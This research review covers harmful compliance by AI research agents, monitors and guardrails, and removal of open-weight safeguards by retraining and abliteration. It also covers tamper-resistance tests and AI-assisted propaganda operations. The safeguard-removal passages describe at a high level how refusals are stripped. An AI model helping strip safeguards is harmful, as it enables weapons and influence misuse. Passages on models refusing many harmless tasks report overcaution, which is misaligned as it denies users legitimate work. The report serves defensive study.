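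The checklist-based score fell by 27% when the researchers changed critical values so that a procedure would no longer work, while measures based on a single overall judgement barely changed. Another established measure fell by 54% when they added safety warnings to an answer without changing the harmful content. The new score's agreement with experts was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 for DeepREJECT. This comparison somewhat favours the new score, because the experts graded answers on the same two qualities that it measures.

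### Newer models and commercial agents

Li and colleagues used their score to test 31 systems on 2,400 hazardous science questions. OpenAI's o3 rejected 82% of the questions on its own, but the commercial agent o3 Deep Research rejected only 45%. The average harm score, which counts refusals as 0, was 0.60 for o3 and 1.60 for the agent. The agent's average was higher because it refused less often. Among the questions each system answered, its score was slightly lower than o3's, at 2.93 compared with 3.37.

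The study's broader claim, that research agents are 32% more harmful on average than ordinary models, is less well supported. The paper gives Google's Gemini Deep Research an overall harm score of 1.86, the second highest of the nine agents in that average. But the agent rejected 63% of the questions and averaged 3.01 on the rest, which should give an overall score of about 1.11.

With Qwen3.5-35B, one open-source agent framework reduced the harm score from 0.98 for the model alone to 0.66. But it also refused 88% of harmless questions, compared with 17% for the model alone, so it would be of little use to honest researchers.

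A drop in refusals is more serious for some models than for others. When o3 does answer, its answers are among the most harmful in the study. GPT-5.4 rejects only 19% of the questions, but its answers are the least harmful of any ordinary model tested, with an average score of 1.78. If a model's safety depends mainly on refusing, an agent that weakens refusals removes most of the protection. A model that leaves the dangerous details out of its answers depends less on refusals, which may be why WebThinker changed GPT-5.4's score so little.

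Recent models still have trouble when the evidence of harm is scattered. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where the user's request was harmless and only the screen revealed the hazard. The agents carried out the harmful action in 71% to 92% of cases without reasoning and in 18% to 52% with it. When the researchers added one sentence about the hazard to the request, the rate fell to between 1% and 22% for every general-purpose model. Those models could evidently respond to the danger when told about it, but often failed to infer it from the screen. Two agents built specially for computer use still carried out the harmful action in 72% and 51% of cases, even with the added sentence.

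Claude Opus 5's caution extended to harmless tasks here too, and it stopped on 24% to 33% of them. GPT-6.1-sol took a harmful action in only 0.2% of cases, but that figure is misleading because in 93% of the runs it was stuck in a loop until it reached the step limit.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, concludes that safety results for a model are not valid evidence about the agent built on it. The agent's behaviour changed in opposite directions with o3 and Qwen3.5-35B, which supports this conclusion. Developers therefore need to test the agent itself.

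### Checks inside the agent

Unlike a chatbot that gives a single reply, an agent can check its work at every stage. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) adds four checks to a research agent and tests them with five models.

| What the check examines | Problem cases missed | Acceptable cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The request | 33–45% | 8–10% |
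| The plan | 10–15% | 16–58% |
| The sources | 65–88% | – |
| The finished report | 41–61% | 0–6% |

Together, the checks raised the share of problem cases the agent handled safely from about 40% to 57%, and in most cases they also reduced unnecessary refusals. In the test with o4-mini, more than half of the gain came from checking the request. These figures are only a rough measure of misuse, because the test also included badly formatted and oversized requests.

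A check on the request works best when the request is openly harmful, because ordinary professional language leaves much less to detect. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5, working with tools, refused least often in the two categories where harmful tasks were worded this way, at 57% for copyright violations and 75% for fraud. The study counted refusals by keywords, so the exact figures are uncertain. A safety reminder at the start helps some models much more than others. In the tests by Gupta, Saha and colleagues, a reminder reduced the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe actions from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

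The plan check misses a harmful project whose steps all look ordinary. It also has to handle plans that change as the agent reads. According to Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, checks that look for departures from the original question have trouble because legitimate research departs from it too. Only about a quarter of the 34 security studies they reviewed dealt with planning.

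Checking sources can't stop an agent from combining harmless pages into a harmful answer. When Zhan and colleagues removed unsafe documents from the search results of their seven-billion-parameter agent, the share of harmful answers fell only from 36% to 35%. Blocking unsafe searches lowered it to 31%.

A check on the finished report can examine the most material, but the harm may not be in the text. In the mining company's study, the only deception may be the name of the made-up institute. A user can also request a harmful report in several innocent-looking parts and combine them afterwards.

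Two other defences performed better in tests. For one, Zhan and colleagues retrained their agent by rewarding safe searches and safe, helpful answers as well as correct ones. Harmful answers fell from 36% to 0.2%, with no loss of accuracy on factual questions. Much of this drop came from searching less, as the agent searched 5% of the time on harmful requests instead of 69%. A smaller model still gave harmful answers to 15% of the requests after the same training, and the researchers did not test the defence on the open web.

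Chen and colleagues used their harm probe as a monitor that reads the model's activations after each step and stops the job when several steps look harmful, so it can respond to harm that builds up gradually. With QwQ-32B, judged compliance fell from 42% to 5%. The researchers warn that the monitor may also stop harmless work, which is a concern for subjects such as toxicology, where a legitimate report contains a lot of dangerous-sounding material. A short job could also finish before enough steps look harmful.

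Both defences depend on whoever runs the agent choosing to use them, which a misuser with an open-weight model has no reason to do.

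## How are safeguards removed from open-weight models, and can that be prevented?

An open-weight model's refusals are its only built-in safeguard, and they are easy to remove. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed them from several of Meta's Llama 3 models. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. The change hardly affected the models' accuracy on questions about the underlying biology.

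### Why the knowledge stays

A language model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict very large amounts of text. If the text includes virology papers, the model learns some virology. Developers then use a much smaller set of examples to train it to answer questions helpfully and decline harmful requests. This later stage changes when the model uses its knowledge but removes little of it.

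Training a model to refuse is like telling a former locksmith who works in a hardware shop not to explain to customers how to open locks. He still knows how, so he can explain it as soon as the shop withdraws the rule. Keeping dangerous material out of the model's training is more like hiring someone who never learned the trade.

Retraining removes the rule by continuing the model's training on examples in which it complies. A few dozen examples can be enough, since they don't have to teach the model any virology. Abliteration involves no new training. The probes of research agents showed that a model's activations contain a signal that differs between requests it refuses and requests it answers. Abliteration changes the weights so that this signal no longer forms, and the model then rarely refuses.

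Both methods can damage other abilities. When Dombrowski and colleagues retrained models, the quality of their answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. Abliteration left the quality almost unchanged, but it can have subtler side effects. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested two abliterated model families on a decision task that the original models never refused in 10,800 attempts, so there were no refusals to remove. The abliterated models still used fewer words expressing uncertainty, which would give a misuser less warning when they were wrong. Their stated confidence also changed, in opposite directions for the two families.

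### How much tampering a model can resist

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. Six kinds retrained the model on harmful material, two retrained it on harmless material, and one altered its activations. For each combination of model and method, the researchers tried 40 variations and kept the one that damaged the safeguards most, as a determined attacker would.

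They scored safety and capability separately. The harmfulness score ran from 0 to 1 and was higher for answers that complied and were specific and convincing. They measured capability with a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and only counted an attack if the model kept at least 90% of its original score. Without this condition, the version of Qwen3-8B with the highest harmfulness score got 18% on the capability test instead of 59%. A model that weak may be of little use to an attacker even if it complies with every request.

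Even with the condition, every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. The ordinary models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Harmless retraining also raised the scores, so a business that adapts a model to its own documents may unintentionally weaken the model's refusals.

Most of these models had no more than eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Hossain and colleagues also ran a few tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which were no harder to tamper with. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the computing power and expertise needed to run and retrain the largest models limit this risk mainly to well-resourced groups, at least until one of them shares an altered copy.

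### Why the danger grows with capability

Since a model is only dangerous if it has both capability and willingness, Dombrowski and colleagues multiply measures of the two:

Effective dangerous capability = accuracy on dangerous knowledge × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of harmless multiple-choice questions on weapons-related subjects that the model answers correctly. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards removed and the original.

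In this example with invented numbers, both models refuse equally often, and tampering affects their refusals equally.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Compliance, original | 4% | 4% |
| Compliance, stripped | 90% | 90% |
| Effective dangerous capability, original | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Effective dangerous capability, stripped | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Safety gap | 0.43 | 0.69 |

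The large model's gap is 1.6 times as big, only because the model contains more knowledge. Testing only the originals would show almost no difference between them. The real Llama models followed this pattern. Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest to 85% for the largest, while nearly all the originals stayed below 0.05 on the combined measure.

The measure somewhat understates how fast the gap grows. The questions have four possible answers, so a model that guesses gets 25%. If you subtract 25 points from both accuracies in the example, the large model's gap is 2.2 times the small one's. But the measure may overstate the danger. A model that picks the right answer from four may be unable to write instructions that work, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that models could be worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones used to test them. They also studied only two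 model families.

### What stripped models do when asked

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. Two of the models were versions with their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests for help with terrorism.

Ordinary refusals also proved unreliable. Across the pilot, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when only the stated purpose of the request changed, from openly harmful to research. Some of this increase may be reasonable, because a real researcher can have a good reason to ask. But a model cannot verify the stated purpose, so refusals that depend on it mostly stop people who say they want to cause harm.

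The models refused outright in 57% of responses, and in another 15% they gave a warning but still supplied the content. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with around two-thirds of those about operational security, planning and autonomous operations. Falcon3, an open-weight model, ranked among the safest, alongside Anthropic's Claude, so an open model can evidently refuse well as long as nobody alters it.

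The pilot is too small to support precise comparisons. It covered 26 of the 152 types of misuse on the organisation's list, with about 90 responses per model, or little more than one for each combination of misuse type and stated purpose. Two stripped models also can't represent the thousands in circulation. The pilot probably underestimates what a persistent user could get from the ordinary models, because it allowed no follow-up questions or jailbreaks.

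### How stripped models spread

Most people who want a model stripped of its safeguards can download one instead of making it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 original stripped models published on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also reports 8,164 compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers. About 89 new originals appeared each month before November 2025, rising to about 338 after new software automated the stripping process.

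These copies stay available when an original disappears, but three accounts had made 52% of them. One of those accounts, which had made 11% of all the copies, has since disappeared from the site. Removing large accounts could therefore make stripped models harder to find.

Other counts use different definitions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) lists 11,598 "uncensored" models with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The most popular of them, with 20 million downloads, is a general-purpose model from the French company Mistral, so the average is a poor measure of demand for models stripped of their safeguards. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, compared with about 600 in 2024.

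There is less evidence about what people do with these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 published applications that use or recommend them, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or hacking. The rest could serve honest or harmful purposes. A published application doesn't show that anybody has committed a crime with it, and criminals who write their own software have little reason to publish it. Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and are more concerned about highly motivated attackers.

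### Can training make refusals harder to remove?

Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive tampering. Some simulate attacks during training and adjust the model until it still refuses after them. Others try to link harmful and useful abilities, so that retraining a model to do harm makes it worse at everything else.

Casper and colleagues found that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers test them, even the best defences resist only several hundred training steps, each a small update to the weights. Even resisting thousands of steps might not be enough, since an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

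Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models and got similarly poor results. Four of the defences changed average harmfulness by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. Two other defences severely damaged the Llama models, lowering their scores on the capability test from 38–46% to 7–9%, and tampering still made those models harmful.

Weak tests can explain some of the earlier optimism. One carefully tuned defence reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately limited attack. Against the full attack, no version of the two defences tuned this way kept the score below 0.82.

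A defence can also protect against one kind of tampering but not others. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested models hardened against retraining. Simpler methods raised attack success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, because the models still contained the harmful knowledge. The paper's own remedy lowered the rates by 10% to 20%.

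The defence in *Gradient Immunity* (2026) keeps a small section of the model out of users' reach, for example through encryption, and assumes that attackers won't remove or replace that section. This might suit a partial release, but someone with all the weights can change any of them.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Attackers can't uncover knowledge that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and left out text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter used only keywords and removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A more selective version had a second model review some of the flagged documents, which added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

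The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing biology through up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences. Harmless retraining quickly disabled one of the leading alternative defences, but it didn't teach the filtered models the missing biology.

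Even 10,000 training steps is a modest amount of computing, as each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. Good training data may be harder to get than computing power, because an attacker has to find out what the model is missing and collect reliable text about it. The research dataset used in these attacks and its related tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and the dataset deliberately covers fairly harmless material.

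But an attacker may not need to retrain the model. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, as they might be inside a research agent with web access. Another defence helped with this, but no tested combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues expect limited uplift in such cases. This repeats the search-engine objection and seems too optimistic for research agents. A model without background knowledge may be worse at choosing what to search for, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

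Filtering has been less successful elsewhere. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. With refusals removed from both, they did about equally well on biology. One likely reason is that many facts in the removed half of a dataset also appear in the remaining half or elsewhere on the web. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) concludes that attackers may still be able to recover filtered capabilities in specialised biology models by retraining them.

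Despite these results, Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences available. It seems to work best when developers remove a whole technical field, and less well when they remove only narrow topics within a field the model otherwise learns.

### Why filtering won't remove persuasion

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data can prevent a model from learning precise scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of documents. They suggest filtering works less well against general tendencies, such as writing abusively or trying to comply with harmful requests, because these don't require precise knowledge. In other studies, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to jailbreak, possibly because the models had learned less about the behaviour they were supposed to avoid.

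None of these studies tested persuasive writing, but the explanation suggests that filtering training data would do little to prevent it. A model doesn't need specialist papers to learn how to write a letter in favour of a mine, because it can learn from adverts, court speeches, restaurant reviews and charity appeals. Removing all of these would make the model much worse at ordinary writing, and it would still learn about people's wishes and fears from novels.

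The mining company can also supply the facts itself, such as how many jobs the pit would create, which residents are worried about their wells and which councillor is undecided. Any model that can write fiction can invent the retired teacher who signs the letter. Influence operations such as the Russian network CopyCop can therefore use open-weight models that lack the rare knowledge filtering is good at removing.

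### Testing the worst case before release

Attackers can change a model after its release, so developers can try to find out beforehand how dangerous it could become. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker with technical experts and millions of dollars for computing, who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch.

Retraining brought refusals close to 0% without a loss of general capability. The researchers then trained the model further in biology, with expert data and web access. It scored higher than human experts on long written questions about biological threats, but remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and lower on the others. In tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, its average score was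 similar to o3's and about three to five points above that of DeepSeek-R1.

Cybersecurity training achieved very little. The original model already complied with the test tasks, and many of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. Neither the gpt-oss models nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability, the level at which OpenAI expects a model to significantly increase the risk of severe harm. The tests contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

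This test was much more serious than measuring how often the published version refuses, but it covered only the attacks OpenAI tried. The researchers used fairly simple agent software and did not put the filtered documents back into training. The model's weights are fixed, but the software people can build around it keeps improving. The researchers expected that even small open-weight models could reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

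Wallace and colleagues compared a retrained gpt-oss with other open models that they had not retrained, so they probably underestimated what was already available and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. This strengthens their conclusion that gpt-oss's marginal risk was small.

Few developers have publicly followed OpenAI's example. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model with published results from retraining tests done before release. Tse and colleagues, writing for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, recommend such tests for the most capable open-weight models, along with lower risk thresholds than for hosted models, which have additional safeguards. Z.AI let selected security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model before it published the weights. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*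 (2026), it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate what a model could do after realistic tampering.

### The case for open weights

Much of what researchers know about safeguards comes from models they could download. To find out why QwQ-32B stopped refusing inside an agent, Chen and colleagues needed access to its activations, which a normal hosted service would not have provided. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study the internals of networks that lack the filtered knowledge. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims about a model, but not how well the training data was filtered, unless the developer publishes the data too.

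Open-weight models also have benefits unrelated to safety research. A downloaded model keeps files private and works without an internet connection. A small company can adapt an existing model instead of paying to train one, and speakers of a language that large providers neglect can improve a model for themselves. Users don't have to worry that a provider will raise its prices, change the model or cut off access. Security teams can adapt a model to their own systems and keep using it during an attack. Tse and colleagues make this case at length. The benefits are real, although Z.AI has a commercial interest in the argument.

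Some people defend stripped models. WYSU reports that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks, and that they can help with cybersecurity research. The developer of a program that automates abliteration objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. He also argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. His objection is reasonable for refusals on politics or sex, where people disagree about what a model should say, but much weaker for instructions that could help somebody kill thousands of people.

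The risks of publishing a model's weights also vary by subject. Withholding one more model would do little to stop propaganda, because many people already have models on their computers that write convincingly. But a model that is much better at biology or hacking than anything people can download could give attackers new abilities. The case for waiting is strongest for such models, since the developer can still publish the weights after further tests, when defenders have had time to prepare. Open models can also help attackers find weaknesses in similar hosted ones, according to Bengio and colleagues.

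## How is propaganda automated in practice?

A propagandist who only needs text can get it from a downloaded model that no longer refuses requests. An influence operation also requires choosing an audience, inventing authors for the material, getting it published and shared, and reporting the results to the client. AI now helps with every part of this work, though far more with some parts than with others.

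Most of the evidence comes from organisations that can benefit from publishing it. Anthropic and OpenAI investigate misuse of their own models and choose which cases to describe, and publishing them can show customers and governments that the companies are vigilant. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations, but the company cannot follow an operation once the content leaves Claude, and relies on outside research for what happened next.

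OpenAI sometimes has a more direct stake in its findings. In June 2026, it exposed one China-linked campaign that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and another that was probably spreading false claims about stolen ChatGPT data. OpenAI needs data centres, and Gizmodo pointed out that the findings could please Republicans who wanted an investigation into foreign influence on opposition to AI. The findings may well be correct, but outsiders can't check the accounts behind them.

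### Choosing an audience

The mining company knows it has to persuade the residents of one valley, but a firm that wants to influence a national election has to sort through millions of voters, which is slow work for human analysts.

Anthropic describes a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia and links it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The operators used Claude to build a system that combined census and electoral data with millions of voter records. The system covered all 222 parliamentary constituencies and focused on race, religion and royalty, which are among the country's most sensitive subjects.

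Anthropic links another network to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile. The network's operators collected material from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. They also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people.

Propagandists also use AI models for more mundane tasks. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the operators of a campaign about the South China Sea had asked ChatGPT to find niche blogs and loosely regulated forums.

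In the documented cases, people set each campaign's goal. A Kenyan operator gave Claude the topic, the talking points and the hashtags, then asked for batches of exactly 50 posts that looked spontaneous. An operator whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates reused the same document across hundreds of sessions to set the goal of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide.

### Drafting the material

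AI probably saves the most labour in drafting. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude wrote some from scratch and based others on real journalists' work, which it rewrote with a political slant for each audience. For example, one version of a story about a town closing its swimming pool might blame immigration, and another might blame spending cuts.

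The operators changed their political position depending on the audience and, apparently, on who was paying. In September 2025, several of the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The network ran 318 articles on Congo, most of which supported the Congolese government's position. Anthropic suspects that a customer had a stake in the conflict, but couldn't confirm who commissioned the work and found no evidence that a government directed it.

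One person can run a similar system. In Bangladesh, a single operator wrote a program that used Claude to generate batches of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories in total. The stories favoured the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and were used in videos for rural supporters with limited literacy. The operator chose the themes, and the program then needed little supervision. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved.

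Professional newsrooms used Claude more like a sub-editor. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users supplied content to Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova had Claude turn local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. An employee of a state-owned outlet used it for captions, short headlines and voiceover scripts. These newsrooms already had editors, so Claude mainly let each person produce more. When Claude marked some claims as unverified, one user told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

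CopyCop's operators appear to draft their text with self-hosted models. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, counts at least 300 sites that the network set up between January and September 2025. The company believes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, runs them with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The GRU reportedly helped pay for the computers that run the models.

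The evidence that CopyCop hosts its own models is fairly strong. Dougan has talked about using an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama, and a television interview showed his software calling a locally run model. Recorded Future is less certain which version he uses, but suggests two uncensored models with eight billion parameters, partly because they are the most popular candidates. One published article gives January 2023 as the end of the model's training data, while the official date for the closest candidate is March 2023. However, the dates in model output are often slightly wrong.

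*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* left open whether propagandists would do better with purpose-built models. Dougan seems to think they would. In January 2025 he complained that there was no very good model for amplifying Russian news, and he said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to train on. But most of the text CopyCop generates is rewritten news, which a small general-purpose model can produce.

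The model doesn't always do this well. Some published articles still contain its remarks to the user, including a request for more context. Recorded Future suggests that removing the model's refusals made it worse at following instructions. That may be part of the explanation, but small models make such mistakes anyway, and evidently nobody read these articles before publication.

### Inventing outlets and people

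Much of CopyCop's generated text serves to make its sites look like real news outlets. When Recorded Future examined 35 sites aimed at the United States, only six had carried one of the network's own fabricated stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 republished news from elsewhere. The sites also had sections on entertainment, lifestyle and technology, like a local newspaper.

The fabricated stories take more human work. Recorded Future attributes most of them to the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, and some to Dougan himself. The stories rely on fake whistleblowers, deepfakes and forged documents. One claimed that Ukraine's president was paying journalists to write negatively about Donald Trump, and cited an almost certainly forged document on presidential letterhead. The number of AI-written articles is therefore a poor measure of how much of the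 operation AI carries out.

The operators of the 70-site network also invented staff and readers for their sites. They signed articles with the names of journalists who didn't exist, gave each site its own X account and used more than 250 other accounts to comment, many with AI-generated profile photos. In the Malaysian operation, a site called Malaysia Pulse republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets as independent Malaysian reporting, without naming the source.

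The Iranian exile network went further and impersonated a real activist. According to Anthropic, its operators had Claude read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise that an AI was involved. Without Claude, the operators would have had to learn the activist's style and keep up with every conversation themselves.

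Copying a real organisation can lend even more authority. The operator linked to the Emirates created a front group that copied a Swiss organisation's identity, and wrote testimony for two people to give to the UN Human Rights Council. Neither speech was to mention the Emirates. In its overview, Anthropic mentions testimony delivered in a live session, but in its detailed description it treats delivery as the goal and says it couldn't confirm whether the testimony reached its audience.

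### Placing and amplifying

In Malaysia, Claude helped build software that managed about 1,000 fake accounts and let its operators choose how many artificial views a politician should receive. One request was for a million views in support of the prime minister. The software recorded figures in the millions for a senior official's account, but Anthropic couldn't verify them.

Much of this work is ordinary online marketing applied to politics. The Kenyan operator used the same template to praise a minister and to advertise shops. Two of the nine operations came from advertising or marketing firms that also did normal commercial work. A client who hires such a firm needs no technical skill and can more easily deny involvement.

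The operations with the widest genuine reach used outlets that already had an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station set up in 2017 by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. The operation also got material onto the national broadcaster, which required people to offer places on a Russian training course for journalists in exchange for airtime.

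CopyCop relies on sympathetic influencers for the same reason. Recorded Future found two of them using identical wording to share articles from a related Russian organisation within 20 minutes of each other. Other Russian networks also repeat the stories, so a reader may see the same claim in several places and assume that different journalists confirmed it.

Some operators get real editors to publish their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes an Iranian campaign that used invented journalists and a Russian one built around a research centre. The Iranian operators used seven false identities to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that nearly 100 articles appeared or reappeared in about a dozen outlets,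 one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. Antoniuk writes for a news service owned by Recorded Future.

The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and help write the pitches. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies. The articles reached an audience that the comments didn't because an editor decided to publish them.

### Reporting to the client

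Operators spend time writing about their own success because clients want to know what they are getting for their money. Writing such reports was the main use of ChatGPT in the Russian campaign, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators wrote the reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them create campaign content with its models. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, also emphasises these reports.

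Chinese-linked operators did much the same. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT to write and polish work reports and to help with code for logging in to several social media platforms. The work reports revealed how they tried to avoid detection.

Such documents give investigators an unusual inside view of an operation, but the people who write them have good reason to exaggerate, and a model can easily turn a weak month into a confident summary with charts. Outsiders can be misled too. OpenAI once overestimated the reach of a Russian-linked operation because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Researchers, including the French government agency VIGINUM, later found that the partnerships were probably fictional.

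AI also takes over some of the office work. The operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write job descriptions and contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator then scored employees' articles and asked Claude which staff to keep or dismiss. When Claude objected to the political weighting in the scores, the operator kept the weighting but gave it a neutral name. In Iran, users at three state-aligned institutions produced manuals, plans and target databases that Anthropic thinks would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office.

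### Reports that borrow the look of research

A long report has advantages over a social media post because a journalist can cite it, an official can attach it to a briefing, and people who never open it may still be impressed that it exists. This is why the mining company wants a study from a made-up institute as well as letters from made-up residents.

A deep research agent could write such a study, but operators have other ways to get one. Three supposed research institutes that investigators and journalists exposed in 2026 obtained their material very differently.

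| Institute | Main source of the research | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| International Burke Institute | Articles copied from real academics and institutes | Wrote promotional posts, made logos and summarised channels |
| Social Research Center | Local staff who apparently didn't know about the Russian operators | Wrote internal reports, forged leaks and audio scripts |
| Hanover Institute | Apparently a language model | Apparently wrote the reports |

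OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how accounts that very likely originated in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be an expert community based in Israel with members such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. Of 36 sampled articles that the institute's website associated with experts, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One was a Migration Policy Institute article that the site attributed to an Australian food scientist and showed with her photograph. The Council on Foreign Relations found at least three of its current and former experts on the site, none of whom had heard of the institute.

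The copied articles served much the same purpose as CopyCop's rewritten news. They surrounded the institute's own "sovereignty index", which favoured Russia, with respectable material. Copying articles may work better than generating them, since the facts and references in a genuine article are usually sound, but the real author may notice.

OpenAI found that its models had not written the site's articles or country reports. Some articles seemed to be machine translations from a Slavic language, including one that called Germany's "traffic light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light. OpenAI can't rule out that the operators used another company's model. It also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences, but couldn't determine whether they were connected to the operators in Russia.

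The Social Research Center presented itself as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region, and much of what it published was original research. Russian operators seem to have controlled it through an invented woman called Mia Clark, and they recruited local people to do the research. Antoniuk reports that these employees apparently worked in good faith and did not know who was behind the centre. Searching their work for signs of AI would therefore have revealed little.

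The operators used ChatGPT for the cruder part of the campaign, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of its false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) adds that the operators impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda. OpenAI saw possible links to Politology, the successor to Wagner's influence branch. Anthropic connects Politology to the radio operation in the Central African Republic.

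The Hanover Institute for Public Policy comes closest to automated research. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) describes it as an Israel-backed site that published almost 14 reports a day on Gaza, genocide and antisemitism. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) notes that none of the reports had a named author. Responsible Statecraft belongs to the Quincy Institute, which campaigns for a more restrained US foreign policy, but Wullman, who writes for an Israeli news site, describes the same basic facts.

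The American advertising firm Piro ran the institute as a subcontractor for the French public relations group Havas. Common Dreams reported that a detection program classified 11 of 12 sampled articles as AI-written with high confidence. Such programs make mistakes, but the pace of publication also points to AI. The institute claimed to cite peer-reviewed research, yet it frequently cited the Israeli military and foreign ministry.

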